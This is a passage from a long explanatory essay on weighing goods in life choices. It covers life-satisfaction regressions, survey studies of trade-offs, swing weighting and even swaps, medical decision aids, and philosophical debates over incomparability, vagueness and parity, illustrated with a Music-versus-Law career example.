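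The choices were also hypothetical, and asking the same people both questions seems to have exaggerated the differences. The share favouring an option differed between the two questions by an average of 10.8 percentage points when the same people answered both, and by 7.4 when different people answered each. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2014), in *Can marginal rates of substitution be inferred from happiness data?*, later studied a real decision with high stakes. They surveyed 561 American medical students just after the students had submitted their rankings of hospital training posts to the national matching system. The trade-offs between features such as prestige implied by the rankings differed substantially from those implied by expected well-being. Life satisfaction came closer to the rankings than momentary happiness did, so it is the better of the common measures for estimating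 trade-offs, but it is still not a substitute for asking what people would choose.

### Asking people to trade satisfaction itself

Another approach is to treat life satisfaction as one aspect of well-being among many and measure how much of it people would give up for other things. In *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) compiled 136 aspects of well-being from work in philosophy, psychology and economics. About 4,600 Americans chose between options that differed on two to six aspects, each of which was "slightly", "somewhat" or "much" higher in one option. In choices about their own lives, people gave the most weight to the overall well-being of themselves and their family. Life satisfaction came 11th, and how much of the time they felt happy came 31st. Power over other people and social status came last, perhaps because people reported the preferences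 they would like to have.

*What Do People Want?* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) replaced the verbal labels with numbers. People first rated 126 aspects of their lives from 0 to 100, then chose between changes of 1 to 8 points in two of them. A person might choose between raising their financial security from 58 to 62 and raising their satisfaction with life from 70 to 73. The main estimates use 574,282 choices by 896 people. They valued a point of life satisfaction about twice as much as a point of the average aspect, but valued a point of the leading aspects of family life, financial security and health 5 to 20 times as much as the average. Parents valued a point of their children's health 67 times as much as the average, which at face value means a parent would give up more than 30 points of life satisfaction for one point of their child's health.

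These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that satisfaction sums up everything people want. Survey respondents were told to hold everything else fixed, including their satisfaction when it was not one of the two options. If they cared about financial security only because it makes them more satisfied, extra security with no extra satisfaction should have been worth nothing to them. Many people probably didn't imagine this correctly, since it is hard to picture your finances improving without feeling better about life. The huge differences in weight are therefore less reliable than the finding that people care about many things besides satisfaction.

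The survey results also don't show that satisfaction is a poor measure of prudential value. The survey asked what people would choose, and people's choices depend on more than what is good for them. Parents, for example, want their children to be healthy for the children's sake. A parent could give up a great deal of satisfaction for a sick child and believe, correctly, that their own life went worse as a result.

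Since respondents may want to look unselfish, Benjamin and colleagues asked people to rate how much social pressure might distort answers about each aspect. Differences in these ratings explained about 15% of the variation in the weights. In the abstract of a revised version, they give a range of estimates with and without a correction for this distortion, and summarise the top priorities as family, money and health. They also found much more variation in weights within demographic groups than between them, so knowing someone's age and sex reveals little about how they would trade one good for another.

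### Scales, adaptation and order

People use rating scales differently. One person reserves 10 for a perfect life, while another gives it to any good year. The simplest differences don't change the estimated rates of exchange between goods. If everyone's answers were twice as spread out, the coefficients on friendship and the logarithm of income would both double, and their ratio would stay the same. But the rates can be biased when scale use is correlated with the goods themselves. If sociable people tend to give high numbers whatever the question, the regression will overstate how much friendship contributes to life satisfaction.

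In the 2025 project, Benjamin and colleagues asked some questions whose true answer should be the same for everyone, such as whether people would hide how much they want a certain thing. Differences between people's answers to these questions mostly reflect how they use the scale, so the researchers corrected for them by subtracting each person's average rating and dividing by the spread of that person's ratings. This correction would be a mistake for life satisfaction, because a person whose ratings are all high may simply have a good life. The researchers also used a 101-point scale because conclusions from scales with only a few options depend more on untestable assumptions.

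*Adaptation*, the tendency to get used to new circumstances, is a more serious difficulty. Suppose the income coefficient in the invented regression is 0.4 just after a pay rise but falls to 0.2 within a few years. The price of an hour with friends then rises from £4,000 to £8,500. We can't tell from the ratings why the coefficient fell. If people really get less out of the money as time passes, the higher price is right for a long-term decision. But if they have only become stricter about what counts as a 7, the extra money may be doing them as much good as before, and the lower price is right.

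Benjamin and colleagues also found in the 2012 study that the order of the questions affected the coefficients. Half the versions listed the twelve parts of life in one order and half in reverse. In *What Do Happiness Data Mean?*, Benjamin, Debnam Guzman and colleagues (2021) found that researchers make inconsistent assumptions about what period people are rating and whether the ratings include their family's interests, sometimes when using the same dataset. If a parent's rating includes how their children are doing, its coefficients mix what is good for the parent with what the parent wants for others.

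### Finding weights or assuming them

A satisfaction regression estimates how strongly people's judgements of their lives respond to friendship, income or achievement, and the estimates can surprise the people who made the judgements. Whether they are also weights on prudential value depends on the theory of well-being. If Sumner is right, they are close to being such weights, provided the judgements are authentic and the regression describes the person in question. On an objective list theory, something can be good for people without affecting how satisfied they are, so the estimates have no special authority.

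Getting used to a lack can reverse the ranking of Music and Law. With coefficients of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, Law won by 3.1 to 2.7. If a musician has lived without close friends for so long that their absence no longer affects the musician's satisfaction, the coefficient on friendship for this person is 0, and Music wins by 2.1 to 1.9. A pluralist who counts friendship as good in itself will say that the musician is satisfied but still lacks something that would make their life better. The regression leaves this out because it gives friendship no weight once the musician is used to living without it.

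A pluralist could add life satisfaction to the list of goods, but it would then need its own weight, which can't be derived from the ratings. The ratings are more useful as a check on the other weights. If lawyers with few friends turn out to be much less satisfied than an applicant expected, the applicant has reason to reconsider giving friendship so little weight. But a pluralist can't use satisfaction data to determine what the weights should be without assuming that goods matter in proportion to how much they satisfy people, which is part of what pluralists dispute.

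## Finding out a person's own weights

Survey averages describe a population, but someone choosing between Music and Law needs their own weights. Asking them "How important is friendship to you, from 0 to 10?" is not enough, because the question leaves out how much friendship is at stake. Most people buying a car would call safety very important, but if every car on the shortlist is about equally safe, safety should hardly affect the choice. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), a UK government guide, gives this example to warn analysts against deriving weights from importance alone.

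*Multi-criteria analysis* (Dodgson, Spackman and colleagues, 2009) makes the same point with an imaginary family buying a toaster. The father cares most about even toasting, until his daughter points out that every toaster on their shortlist toasts evenly. The family then gives evenness 15 points out of 100 and the £12 difference in price 30.

### Swing weighting

*Swing weighting* builds the range into the question. For Music and Law it works like this:

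1. Write down the worst and best level of each good among the options. Pleasure runs from 4 to 5, friendship from 3 to 6 and achievement from 4 to 9.
2. Imagine a career with the worst level of everything, which here means 4 for pleasure, 3 for friendship and 4 for achievement.
3. Decide which good you would most like to move from its worst level to its best, and give that move, or "swing", a weight of 100.
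4. Weight the other swings against it. A swing that matters half as much gets 50.
5. Credit each career with the full weight of a good if it has the best level, nothing if it has the worst, and a proportionate share in between. Then add up the credits.

Suppose the person picks achievement in step 3, then gives friendship 80 and pleasure 30. Music has the best level of achievement and the worst of the other two goods, so it scores 100. Law scores 80 + 30 = 110, so it ranks higher.

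Stretching every column to the same length caused trouble earlier because it changed the weights without anyone noticing. Swing weighting also stretches the columns, but the person sets the weights afterwards, knowing the ranges. On the original scales, this person's answers give weights of 30 per point of pleasure, about 27 per point of friendship and 20 per point of achievement. Achievement has the most valuable swing but the least valuable points, so whether "achievement matters most to me" is true depends on which of these the person means.

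The result is also easy to test. Law comes out ahead as long as the friendship swing gets more than 70. Someone who is unsure where to put it between 75 and 90 doesn't need a more exact number, but someone whose range is 60 to 90 doesn't yet have an answer.

### Even swaps

Hammond, Keeney and Raiffa (1998), in *Even swaps*, proposed a method that needs no weights. The person rewrites one option on paper, making it worse on one good and better on another so that it is exactly as good overall as before. The aim is to make the options equal on some good, which can then be ignored in comparing them.

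| | Pleasure | Friendship | Achievement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| Law | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Law after one swap | 4 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Law after two swaps | 4 | 3 | 9.5 |

In the first swap, the person lowers Law's pleasure to 4 and decides that 1.5 more points of achievement would exactly make up for it. In the second, they lower Law's friendship to 3 and raise its achievement by 4 points to compensate. The revised Law equals Music on pleasure and friendship and leads by half a point on achievement. Since each version of Law is as good as the one before, the original Law is better than Music.

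These answers agree with the swing weights above, but the two methods can give different results. In a swap, the person can take account of everything else in the career. For example, they might want more compensation for losing friends in a job they don't enjoy, which a fixed weight can't express. The even swaps method therefore doesn't require the independence condition behind the additive rule. But the person must find an exact point of balance each time, and small errors carry through to the end. If the person had asked for 3.4 points in the second swap instead of 4, Law would have finished at 8.9 and lost. *Smart-Swaps* (Mustajoki and Hämäläinen, 2007) describes software that takes people through the swaps and offers suggestions.

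Medical researchers use a related method, the *time trade-off*, in which they ask how many remaining years in full health a person would give up to avoid living in a particular condition (Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues, 2021, *Clarifying Values*). If someone is equally willing to live 15 years in full health or 20 years in chronic pain, they value a year in pain at three-quarters of a healthy year.

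### How the answers go wrong

People often fail to adjust their weights when the range changes. Suppose that after settling on weights of 30, 80 and 100, the chooser adds Teaching, which scores 7 for pleasure, 2 for friendship and 6 for achievement. Pleasure now runs from 4 to 7 instead of 4 to 5, so its weight should triple to 90. Friendship runs from 2 to 6, so its weight should rise to about 107. With the new weights, Law still comes first, with 137 to Teaching's 130 and Music's 127. If the chooser keeps the old weights, Music comes first, with 120 to Law's 90 and Teaching's 70.

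Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber found in 1993 that people adjust their weights too little when the range of an attribute changes. In 1995 Gregory Fischer compared several methods and found that direct ratings of importance responded least to the range and explicit trade-offs responded most, with swing weights in between. Fischer's result is a good reason to avoid importance ratings, but it also means that swing weighting only partly solves the problem it was designed for.

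Another error comes from how finely someone divides the list of goods. In 1988 Weber, Franz Eisenführ and Detlof von Winterfeldt asked people to weight three objectives, described by three, four, five or six attributes. With several weighting methods, objectives got more total weight when the researchers described them in more detail. If our chooser split achievement into mastery and recognition and gave each swing 60, achievement would count for 120 and Music would beat Law. Whoever writes the list therefore influences the weights. Fletcher's list has separate entries for happiness and pleasure, which together could easily get more weight than a single entry would.

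People also give different answers when they choose between options than when they adjust one option to match another. Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Paul Slovic showed this in 1988 with two programmes for reducing the roughly 600 deaths a year on Israel's roads. The first would cut deaths to 500 at a cost of $55 million, and the second would cut them to 570 for $12 million, so the first would save 70 more lives at about $614,000 each. When asked to choose, 67% of people picked the first programme. Other people saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the two equally attractive. Only 4% of them gave an answer that implied a preference for the first programme.

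Tversky and colleagues called this the *prominence effect*. When people choose, they tend to favour the option that is better on the most important attribute, perhaps because that is easy to justify. Matching makes them think about amounts. Even swaps are a kind of matching, so someone could arrive at Law through swaps and then pick Music when asked outright, because they think achievement matters most. Neither answer is automatically the true one, so it seems better to use both methods and, if the answers differ, to find out whether the person overlooked the other goods when choosing or undervalued achievement when matching.

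Some people refuse to trade certain goods at all. In a 2000 study by Philip Tetlock and colleagues, people judged a hospital administrator who could spend $1 million on saving a young boy or on the hospital's other needs. They thought less of an administrator who saved the boy after long deliberation than of one who saved him without hesitation. When the choice was between two boys, they thought better of an administrator who deliberated for longer. Tetlock's later work suggests that people object less to such trades when someone describes the money as a means to something equally sacred, such as saving other lives.

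A person may refuse to say how much achievement would make up for losing friendship. The refusal could mean that friendship has lexical priority for them, that they can't make the comparison, or that they find the question offensive. An interviewer can learn more by asking about past decisions. Someone who says that no career success could make up for seeing less of their friends, but who has twice moved cities for work, is probably willing to trade one for the other at some rate but dislikes stating it.

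### Constructed preferences

These effects are puzzling if people have fixed weights and just report them. Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and other psychologists concluded that people often *construct* their preferences when asked for them, and that the way they are asked affects the result. In a 1971 experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic had 173 students choose between bets with a high chance of winning a little and bets with a low chance of winning more. The students later put a price on each bet, and 73% of them gave the other bet a higher price every time they had chosen the likelier one.

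In a review of medical trials, Witteman and colleagues also found that the method used to help patients clarify their values affected which attributes seemed important. In one trial, with 104 adults considering screening for colorectal cancer, the method affected which feature of a test people called most important, but not which test they chose or whether they intended to have one.

Designers of these methods often accept the point. Dodgson and colleagues write that their approach helps people develop coherent preferences rather than assuming they have them at the start. On this view, our chooser's 80 for friendship is partly a decision about how much friendship should count. Baruch Fischhoff suggested in 1991 that people have ready answers to some familiar questions but only basic values to reason from when a question is new. People can do that reasoning well or badly, so the decision needn't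 be arbitrary. An answer that a person still gives under a second method and different wording has a better claim to be their own than their first reply to a questionnaire.

### Whether the mind has a common currency

People might construct their preferences and still have a single mental scale of value, which they read unreliably. Walasek and Brown (2023) argue in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* that there is no such scale. They think people compare options only in terms of a particular "covering value", their term for Chang's covering consideration, and that different covering values have no common unit.

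The main example is a university choosing between two job candidates. One has an h-index (a measure of how often other researchers cite someone's work) of 62 and a teaching rating of 4 out of 10. The other has an h-index of 40 and a teaching rating of 7. If research and teaching are separate covering values, a lead of 22 on the h-index can neither outweigh nor fail to outweigh a lead of 3 on teaching. Trade-offs are still possible within a single covering value. For example, extraversion and conscientiousness might both make someone a better teacher, so more of one could make up for less of the other.

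Walasek and Brown admit that it is hard to prove that people have no common currency for comparing options, so they argue that some puzzling findings are less surprising without one. People's choices between two options often change when someone adds a third, which could happen because the new option changes which covering value they have in mind. The amount people will pay to avoid pain depends heavily on how much money they have available at the time. In experiments on choosing apartments that differed in rent and distance from the city centre, people who could answer "cannot compare" did so almost 20% of the time, mostly when they would otherwise have said they were indifferent.

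If the theory is right, people who care about several covering values can decide only by picking one of them or by counting how many favour each option. Counting can produce circular preferences, like those among Music, Law and Teaching, and Walasek and Brown accept that this will sometimes make people's choices inconsistent. The evidence that Regenwetter and colleagues reviewed suggests that circular preferences are rare, which is awkward for this prediction. Walasek and Brown could reply that people usually decide by a single covering value, which doesn't produce circular preferences.

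Jonathan Baron objected that some trade-offs are easy. A pregnant woman with a dangerous brain infection would not hesitate to accept a treatment that raised her risk of miscarriage by 0.00001. Walasek and Brown reply that she could be using a simple rule that puts one value first, without converting both risks into a common currency. This explains the easy case, but she would presumably hesitate if the added risk were 10%, and might refuse at 50%. A rule that always put her survival first wouldn't produce that pattern. A rule with a threshold might, but to set the threshold she would have to consider how bad each risk was, which looks a lot like making a trade-off.

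Another objection comes from neuroscience. Activity in parts of the prefrontal cortex rises with how much people value things as different as money, smells and attractive faces, and in one experiment it tracked the rate at which people traded money for a look at the faces. Walasek and Brown answer that this activity might look the same if the brain used a simpler method, such as deciding by whichever attribute varies most between the options. Hayden and Niv (2021) also argue that the brain doesn't represent value in a common currency. The neuroscientist Camillo Padoa-Schioppa objected that the simpler method fails when goods differ in kind, presumably because one can't say which varies more without a common unit.

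Researchers still disagree about whether people make decisions using a common currency of value. *The Case for Value as a Common Currency in Decision-Making* defends the idea by distinguishing a currency that people use while deciding from one they use while learning, and by separating claims about brain mechanisms from economists' mathematical models. *Multiple Decision-Making Systems and the Common Currency Hypothesis* argues that a single currency is unlikely to settle conflicts between the brain's different decision systems, but allows that some of those systems contain one.

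Whether people have an innate scale for comparing goods matters less to someone weighing careers than it might seem. People have no innate unit for comparing a mortgage with a pension, but they can learn to compare them on paper. If Walasek and Brown are right, swing weighting does not measure weights the person already had, but it could still be a reasonable way to decide how much each good should count. Whether the goods themselves are comparable is a separate question that brain scans cannot answer.

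### Trials in medicine

Medical researchers have tested on a large scale whether helping people weigh their options improves their decisions. Patients often have to trade length of life against comfort and the ability to function, so the best treatment can depend on what matters to them. A *patient decision aid* is a booklet, video or website that sets out the options with their benefits and harms and helps patients work out what they care about.

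The latest Cochrane review, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), includes 209 randomised trials that compared decision aids with usual care. The trials involved 107,698 participants and covered 71 decisions.

| Outcome | Effect of decision aids | Trials | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed choice that fits the person's values | 1.75 times as likely | 21 | 9,377 |
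| Knowledge, out of 100 | 11.9 points higher | 107 | 25,492 |
| Indecision about personal values | 7.9 points lower | 55 | 11,880 |
| Regret about the decision | No clear difference | 22 | 3,707 |

The reviewers had high certainty in the last three results and moderate certainty in the first. Using an aid during a consultation lengthened it by only 1.5 minutes on average. But decision aids combine information with help weighing it, and much of the benefit may come from the information. The first outcome doesn't show how much each contributes, because a choice counts as a success only if the patient was also well informed.

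Witteman and colleagues come closer to isolating the weighing. They reviewed 33 articles reporting trials of 43 *values clarification methods*, which range from listing pros and cons to full decision analysis with calculated scores. The control groups got no such exercise, or only a suggestion to think about what mattered to them. The studies had between 30 and 1,731 participants. In the 11 trials that reported whether people's choices matched their stated values, the exercises reduced the share of mismatches by 4 percentage points. In 14 trials they reduced *decisional conflict*, which includes feeling unsure and unclear about one's values, by a fifth of a standard deviation. Both effects are small, and the second varied a lot between trials.

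Decision analysis did best at getting people to choose in line with their values. Witteman and colleagues warn that this result may be partly circular. These methods calculate which option fits a person's stated values and show them the answer, and researchers then check whether the person chose an option that fits. Someone who followed the calculation would count as a success even if they had stated their values hastily. Also, 18 of the 43 trials used hypothetical decisions, and many of the participants in those trials were imagining that they had cancer.

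In a trial of 99 people with advanced gastrointestinal cancer, a structured conversation about end-of-life care improved communication but increased distress. In another trial, a values clarification exercise reduced regret, but only a year after people had acted on their decision, so a study that followed patients for a few weeks would have missed the effect.

### From treatments to careers and relationships

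Like these medical decisions, career choices have no option that is best for everyone. The trials therefore give some reason to expect that people would choose more in line with their values if they learned the facts about each career and then weighed them explicitly. If the medical results are a guide, learning the facts may help more than weighing them.

The main difference is that patients usually get estimates of what each treatment does, whereas nobody can give an aspiring musician a comparable estimate of how many close friends they will have at 45. So errors in the scores may matter more than errors in the weights, and an afternoon with working musicians might help more than another round of swaps. Medical aids also tend to use a fixed list of attributes, and Witteman and colleagues caution that this may leave people no room to add their own. This problem is probably worse for careers,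 where people want a wider variety of things.

Relationships are a harder case. A couple deciding where to live can each do a swing weighting and compare the results, which may reveal that they disagree about only one good. But someone who calculates how much income would make up for losing their partner is like Tetlock's administrator. The partner may reasonably mind the calculation itself, even if it came out in the partner's favour.

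## When weighing does not settle it: ignorance, vagueness, incomparability and parity

Someone can work through swing weights and even swaps and still not know whether Music or Law is better. Suppose a person is sure that pleasure deserves a weight of 0.2 but can say only that achievement's weight is between 0.25 and 0.45. The three weights add up to 1, so friendship's weight is whatever remains.

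| Weight on achievement | Weight on friendship | Music | Law | Law with pleasure at 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.55 | 4.70 | 5.30 | 5.40 |
| 0.325 | 0.475 | 5.15 | 5.15 | 5.25 |
| 0.45 | 0.35 | 5.90 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

Law is better at the low end of the range, Music is better at the high end, and the two tie at 0.325. The person may not know which weight is correct. Or the word "better" may be vague, or the careers may be incomparable, roughly equal or on a par. It matters which of these is true, because more investigation can help only if the problem is ignorance.

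### The small-improvement test

Raz used a simple test to show that calling the careers equally good can be a mistake. Let Law+ be the legal career with its pleasure score raised from 5 to 5.5, and let the covering consideration be how well the person's life would go.

1. Neither Music nor Law is better than the other.
2. Law+ is better than Law.
3. Law+ is not better than Music.
4. So Music and Law are not equally good.

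The conclusion follows because anything better than one of two equally good options is also better than the other. If two suitcases weigh the same, putting a book in one makes it heavier than the other. Premise 1 already rules out "better" and "worse", so none of the three usual relations holds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, R. Duncan Luce published a version of the test for preferences in 1958, before Raz's, and credited it to Howard Raiffa.

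In the table, the improvement adds 0.1 to Law at every weight, so Law+ is always better than Law. But the weight at which Law ties with Music rises only from 0.325 to 0.3375, and Music is still better at any higher weight. Even if Law's pleasure score rose to 10, Law would do no better than equal Music at the highest weight in the range. A smaller improvement to Music would settle the comparison, since 1.1 more points of friendship would make Music better at every weight.

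The test by itself rules out only equality. Premise 1 is an assumption, and a person who merely can't tell which career is better has no grounds for assuming it. But that person will probably answer the questions the same way as someone who knows that neither is better.

In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang (2002) gives a version that doesn't rely on a verdict about any particular pair. She considers a series of legal careers that differ only in salary, with the best-paid one better than Music and the worst-paid one worse. She assumes that one extra dollar can't turn a career from worse than a very different career into better than it. Then at some salary in between, Law is neither better nor worse than Music. If the two were equally good at that salary, 50 cents more would make Law better and 50 cents less would make it worse, so a single dollar would turn it from worse into better, which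 the assumption rules out. They are therefore not equally good either.

This avoids relying on anyone's opinion of lawyers and clarinettists, but it depends instead on the assumption about the dollar. Anyone who believes in an exact but hidden ranking will say that some dollar does make the difference. The assumption also resembles the claim that one grain can't turn a collection of sand into a heap, so its appeal may come from vagueness.

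### Ignorance

We would expect a person comparing two very different lives to hesitate, whether or not one of them is better. In a real career choice, much of what the person doesn't know concerns the scores. The scores in the table are stipulated, so the unknown fact here would have to be about the weights. For example, the correct weight on achievement might be 0.31, in which case Law is slightly better.

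Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, offer a general reason to think that there is always such a fact. They argue that if two things can each be assessed for how good they are, then one is at least as good as the other, and that the same holds for other comparatives. They cite inferences that people make without hesitation. If Law isn't as good as Music, it seems to follow that Music is better. If Law is no worse than Music, it seems to follow that Law is at least as good. Neither inference would be valid if the careers could be incommensurable, because Law could then fail to be as good as Music without Music being better. The inferences seem just as valid with "beautiful" or "interesting" in place of "good", and even with invented words.

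Some phrases look like counterexamples. Suppose *The Lord of the Rings* is the more entertaining book and Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* the more edifying one. Then neither book is "at least as edifying and entertaining as" the other. Dorr and colleagues reply that this phrase just joins two separate comparisons, and that similar phrases would also violate principles that hardly anyone wants to give up. That seems right, and in any case "better for a person" differs from this phrase because it allows a gain in one good to make up for a loss in another.

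Dorr and colleagues also argue from Strong Monotonicity, the principle that anything good is better than anything that isn't. Suppose Law+ just counts as a good career and Law just falls short of being one. If Music is good, it is better than Law, and if Music is not good, Law+ is better than Music. Either way, one premise of the small-improvement test is false. *In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson 2024) replies to the arguments from this principle and defends the possibility of incomparability.

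The principle is less secure if a range of weights is acceptable. Suppose a career counts as good when it scores at least 5 at every weight in the range. Law+ is then good and Music is not, because Music scores only 4.70 at the low end. Yet Law+ isn't better than Music at every weight, since Music scores 0.9 higher at the high end. Dorr and colleagues could answer that this defines "definitely good" rather than "good", but someone who believes in gaps will want to know why the two must differ.

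If the argument from language succeeds, it counts against incomparability and parity but not against vagueness. Dorr and colleagues accept that comparatives are often vague, and insist only that even in vague cases one of the two things is at least as good as the other. So their argument doesn't establish that the person choosing a career is ignorant of anything.

The main difficulty for the ignorance diagnosis is that people who seem to know everything relevant still give the answers in the small-improvement test. Chang's example is a choice between coffee and jasmine tea. You might judge that neither tastes better to you, and that a slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would taste better than the original tea but not better than the coffee. It is hard to believe that either the coffee or the original tea tastes better to you and you can't find out which. Jeff McMahan suggested that you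 might no longer remember the taste of the coffee clearly by the time you drink the tea, so Chang substitutes two dresses hanging side by side.

People don't have this kind of authority over which career is better for them. For cases like that, Chang imagines a committee that compares the published work of two philosophers and, after long and careful research, concludes that neither has shown more talent. Chang thinks the committee has positive evidence for this conclusion, and that anyone who says it is mistaken must explain why careful people make the same mistake so often. This example is less convincing than the coffee one, because failing to separate the candidates after so much work is good evidence that any gap is small, but much weaker evidence that there is no gap.

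A better objection to the ignorance diagnosis is that nothing seems to make one weight correct. Hans Kamp described two people, one quicker-witted and the other much better at solving mathematical problems, and pointed out that we have no agreed way to weigh these two signs of cleverness. If the right weight on achievement is 0.31 and not 0.32, some fact about the person or about well-being must explain why, and it is hard to think what that fact could be.

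### Vagueness

The word "bald" has borderline cases that counting hairs wouldn't settle, and "better" may have them too. On this diagnosis, each weight in the range is an acceptable way of making "better" precise. It is definitely true that one career is better or that they are equally good, because this holds at every weight, but it isn't definite which. Premise 1 of the small-improvement test, that neither career is better, is not true, because it holds only at a weight of 0.325. On this view, people who accept the premise have confused "neither is definitely better" with "definitely, neither is better".

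This explanation has the advantage of relying on something everyone already believes in. In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, Broome argues that it is the only explanation needed. His example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student in occupied France, who could stay with his mother or try to join the Free French in Britain. Leaving would be better if the journey were easy enough, and staying would be better if it were dangerous enough. Broome asks whether the cases in between are all borderline, or whether they include some where neither option is better and the two are definitely not equally good.

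Broome's original argument against such a zone used the *collapsing principle*. For careers, it implies that if it is false that Music is better than Law, but not false that Law is better than Music, then it is true that Law is better. The reasoning is that there is at least some case for calling Law better and none for calling Music better, which ought to be enough.

Suppose there is a zone of legal careers that are definitely neither better nor worse than Music. A legal career that keeps improving eventually leaves the zone. If "better" is vague, the first versions outside the zone are borderline cases of being better than Music. Music is definitely not better than any of these versions, and the collapsing principle then implies that each is definitely better than Music, which contradicts the assumption that they are borderline. So if "better" is vague in this way, there is no such zone.

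The collapsing principle is false as a general rule. In Luke Elson's counterexample, which Broome accepts, a traveller prefers any large country to any that isn't large, and has no other preferences about holidays. China is definitely large, Ireland definitely isn't, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is definitely not a better destination than France, while France has a claim to be better than Ireland. The principle therefore implies that France is definitely better, which is possible only if France is definitely large. The same reasoning about France and China implies that France is definitely not large.

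Dorr and colleagues give another counterexample to the collapsing principle. A sculptor is soldering a bronze crown onto a bronze statue, and it is unclear whether the crown is part of the statue yet. The statue is definitely not lighter than the original bronze and has a claim to be heavier, so by the principle it is heavier. It is definitely not heavier than the original bronze plus the crown and has a claim to be lighter, so by the same principle it is lighter. The statue would then include some of the crown but not all of it, which is absurd. *Broome's argument against value incomparability* (2004) had already called the principle dubious, and *Does the Collapsing Principle Rule Out Borderline Cases* judges it "somewhat implausible".

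Broome now treats the principle as weak evidence, since the holiday example is contrived and the principle may hold in ordinary cases. He gives more weight to *gradation*, the idea that as the legal career improves, its standing against Music should improve too. Vagueness explains this easily, because better versions of Law are better than Music on more ways of making "better" precise. In the example, Law is better than Music over 37.5% of the range, and Law+ over about 44%. In a zone where every version of Law is definitely neither better nor worse than Music, all the versions would seem to have the same standing. Broome admits that something other than vagueness might explain the gradation, so this argument isn't conclusive.

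Chang objects to the vagueness diagnosis because people can settle borderline cases arbitrarily, but not hard comparisons. Suppose Jack and Jill have to sort people into "bald" and "not bald", with nothing depending on the result. Herbert is a borderline case. If Jack puts him in one group and Jill puts him in the other, they have no real disagreement, and either could have tossed a coin. But if they disagree about whether Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo, they can give reasons, and a coin toss would not answer the question. The same is true if they disagree about how much weight friendship has in a good life, because they aren't just proposing different definitions of "better".

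This is a serious objection to anyone who treats the range from 0.25 to 0.45 as a matter of words. Chang allows that there could be another kind of vagueness whose borderline cases people can argue about, but thinks its defenders need to explain what it is. In *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, Elson argues that vagueness can explain most of the puzzling features of incommensurable options without the collapsing principle. The vagueness diagnosis can therefore survive the failure of Broome's best-known argument, but its defenders must still explain why disagreements about weights seem substantive.

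### Incomparability

If the premises of the small-improvement test are true and there is no fourth value relation, then Music and Law are incomparable. Raz accepted this conclusion. He had a separate argument that starts from what it is to have a friend or a spouse.

Most people would be indignant if someone offered them a large sum of money to leave their spouse for a month. Raz thought this indignation reflects a social convention in which refusing to measure companionship against money is part of what makes a person capable of companionship. The incomparability is then *constitutive* of the relationship. Raz did not conclude that companionship is worth more than any sum of money, since that would mean everyone who chose money over companionship was acting against reason. On his view, they have chosen a life that may be fulfilling in other ways but has no room for that kind of relationship.

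Chang objects that this makes incomparability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in. Another problem is that the argument shows at most that friends and spouses must *believe* that companionship and money are incomparable, and a belief can be part of a relationship without being true. People who would reject the offer may still take a well-paid job that keeps them away from home for a month. They may be offended by the idea of selling their spouse's company, not by comparing it with other things. Nobody is offering to buy the friendships of someone who chooses Music, so Raz's argument gives little reason to think that Music and Law are incomparable.

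Elizabeth Anderson argues from the purpose of comparisons. On Anderson's account, to call something good is roughly to say that it is rational to value it, and a comparison with no practical function is neither true nor false. Anderson describes three ways in which a comparison can lack a function:

- It may be pointless, as ranking every work of art by its overall value would be.
- It may crowd out whims and moods that ought to have free play, as on a leisurely Sunday afternoon.
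- The goods may have such different roles that comparing their overall value makes no sense. If you could save your dying mother only by giving up a friendship, you would ask what you owe to each of them, not which is worth more.

Chang replies that people sometimes need to make comparisons that look pointless in general, and that whims should decide only a small range of choices. On the third case, Chang answers that two goods can be comparable without sharing some further property that makes them comparable. The first reply applies to careers, since someone with offers from an orchestra and a law firm has an obvious use for comparing the two, even if ranking all possible lives is pointless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Anderson's view is closer to indeterminacy than to incomparability, because it makes the comparison neither true nor false.

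Differences in kind also don't guarantee incomparability. A career in music with no success, no friends and little pleasure is plainly worse than Law, although it offers the same kinds of good as a successful one. Anyone who thinks a successful career in music is incomparable with Law has to explain how improving a career that is worse than Law can make it incomparable with Law.

### Rough equality

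Griffin and Parfit thought that options like these are comparable, but only roughly. In Parfit's example, two poets and a novelist are competing for a literary prize. The Novelist is no worse than the First Poet, and no better either. Although the Second Poet has a slight edge over the First, it doesn't follow that the Second Poet also beats the Novelist. Parfit concluded that the First Poet and the Novelist are *roughly equal*. He meant that the comparison itself is imprecise, and would remain so for someone who knew all the facts and used no vague words. He didn't mean that the difference between them is small, or that it hardly matters who wins.

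The idea fits the way people talk about close decisions, but "equal" is a misleading word for a relation that behaves so differently from equality. In *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, Chang (2005) makes a similar complaint about Nien-hê Hsieh's proposal that two things are equally good if they belong to the same "clump" of value. Chang points out that this isn't equality as we know it, because if Law and Law+ are both in Music's clump, each is equal to Music even though Law+ is better than Law.

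It is also unclear what rough equality adds to the result of the small-improvement test. Griffin thought people should treat roughly equal options like equal ones, while Parfit thought people should treat them like incomparable ones, so even the term's practical meaning is unsettled. Chang reads Parfit as keeping three basic relations, each of which can be precise or rough, whereas parity is a fourth relation. Rabinowicz, however, defines Parfit's relation in the same way as parity.

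### Parity and the chaining argument

Chang's case for parity uses the observation that very bad versions of a thing are easy to compare. Her example is the creativity of Mozart, Michelangelo and Talentlessi, an invented sculptor who is terrible.

1. Mozart and Michelangelo pass the small-improvement test, so neither is more creative and they are not equally creative.
2. Mozart is more creative than Talentlessi, so the two are comparable.
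3. A long series of possible sculptors connects Talentlessi to Michelangelo, and each differs from the next by a small change in a single respect.
4. If two very different artists are comparable, a small change of this kind in one of them can't make them incomparable.
5. Applying step 4 all the way along the series, Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo.
6. Since none of the usual three relations holds between them, some fourth relation does.

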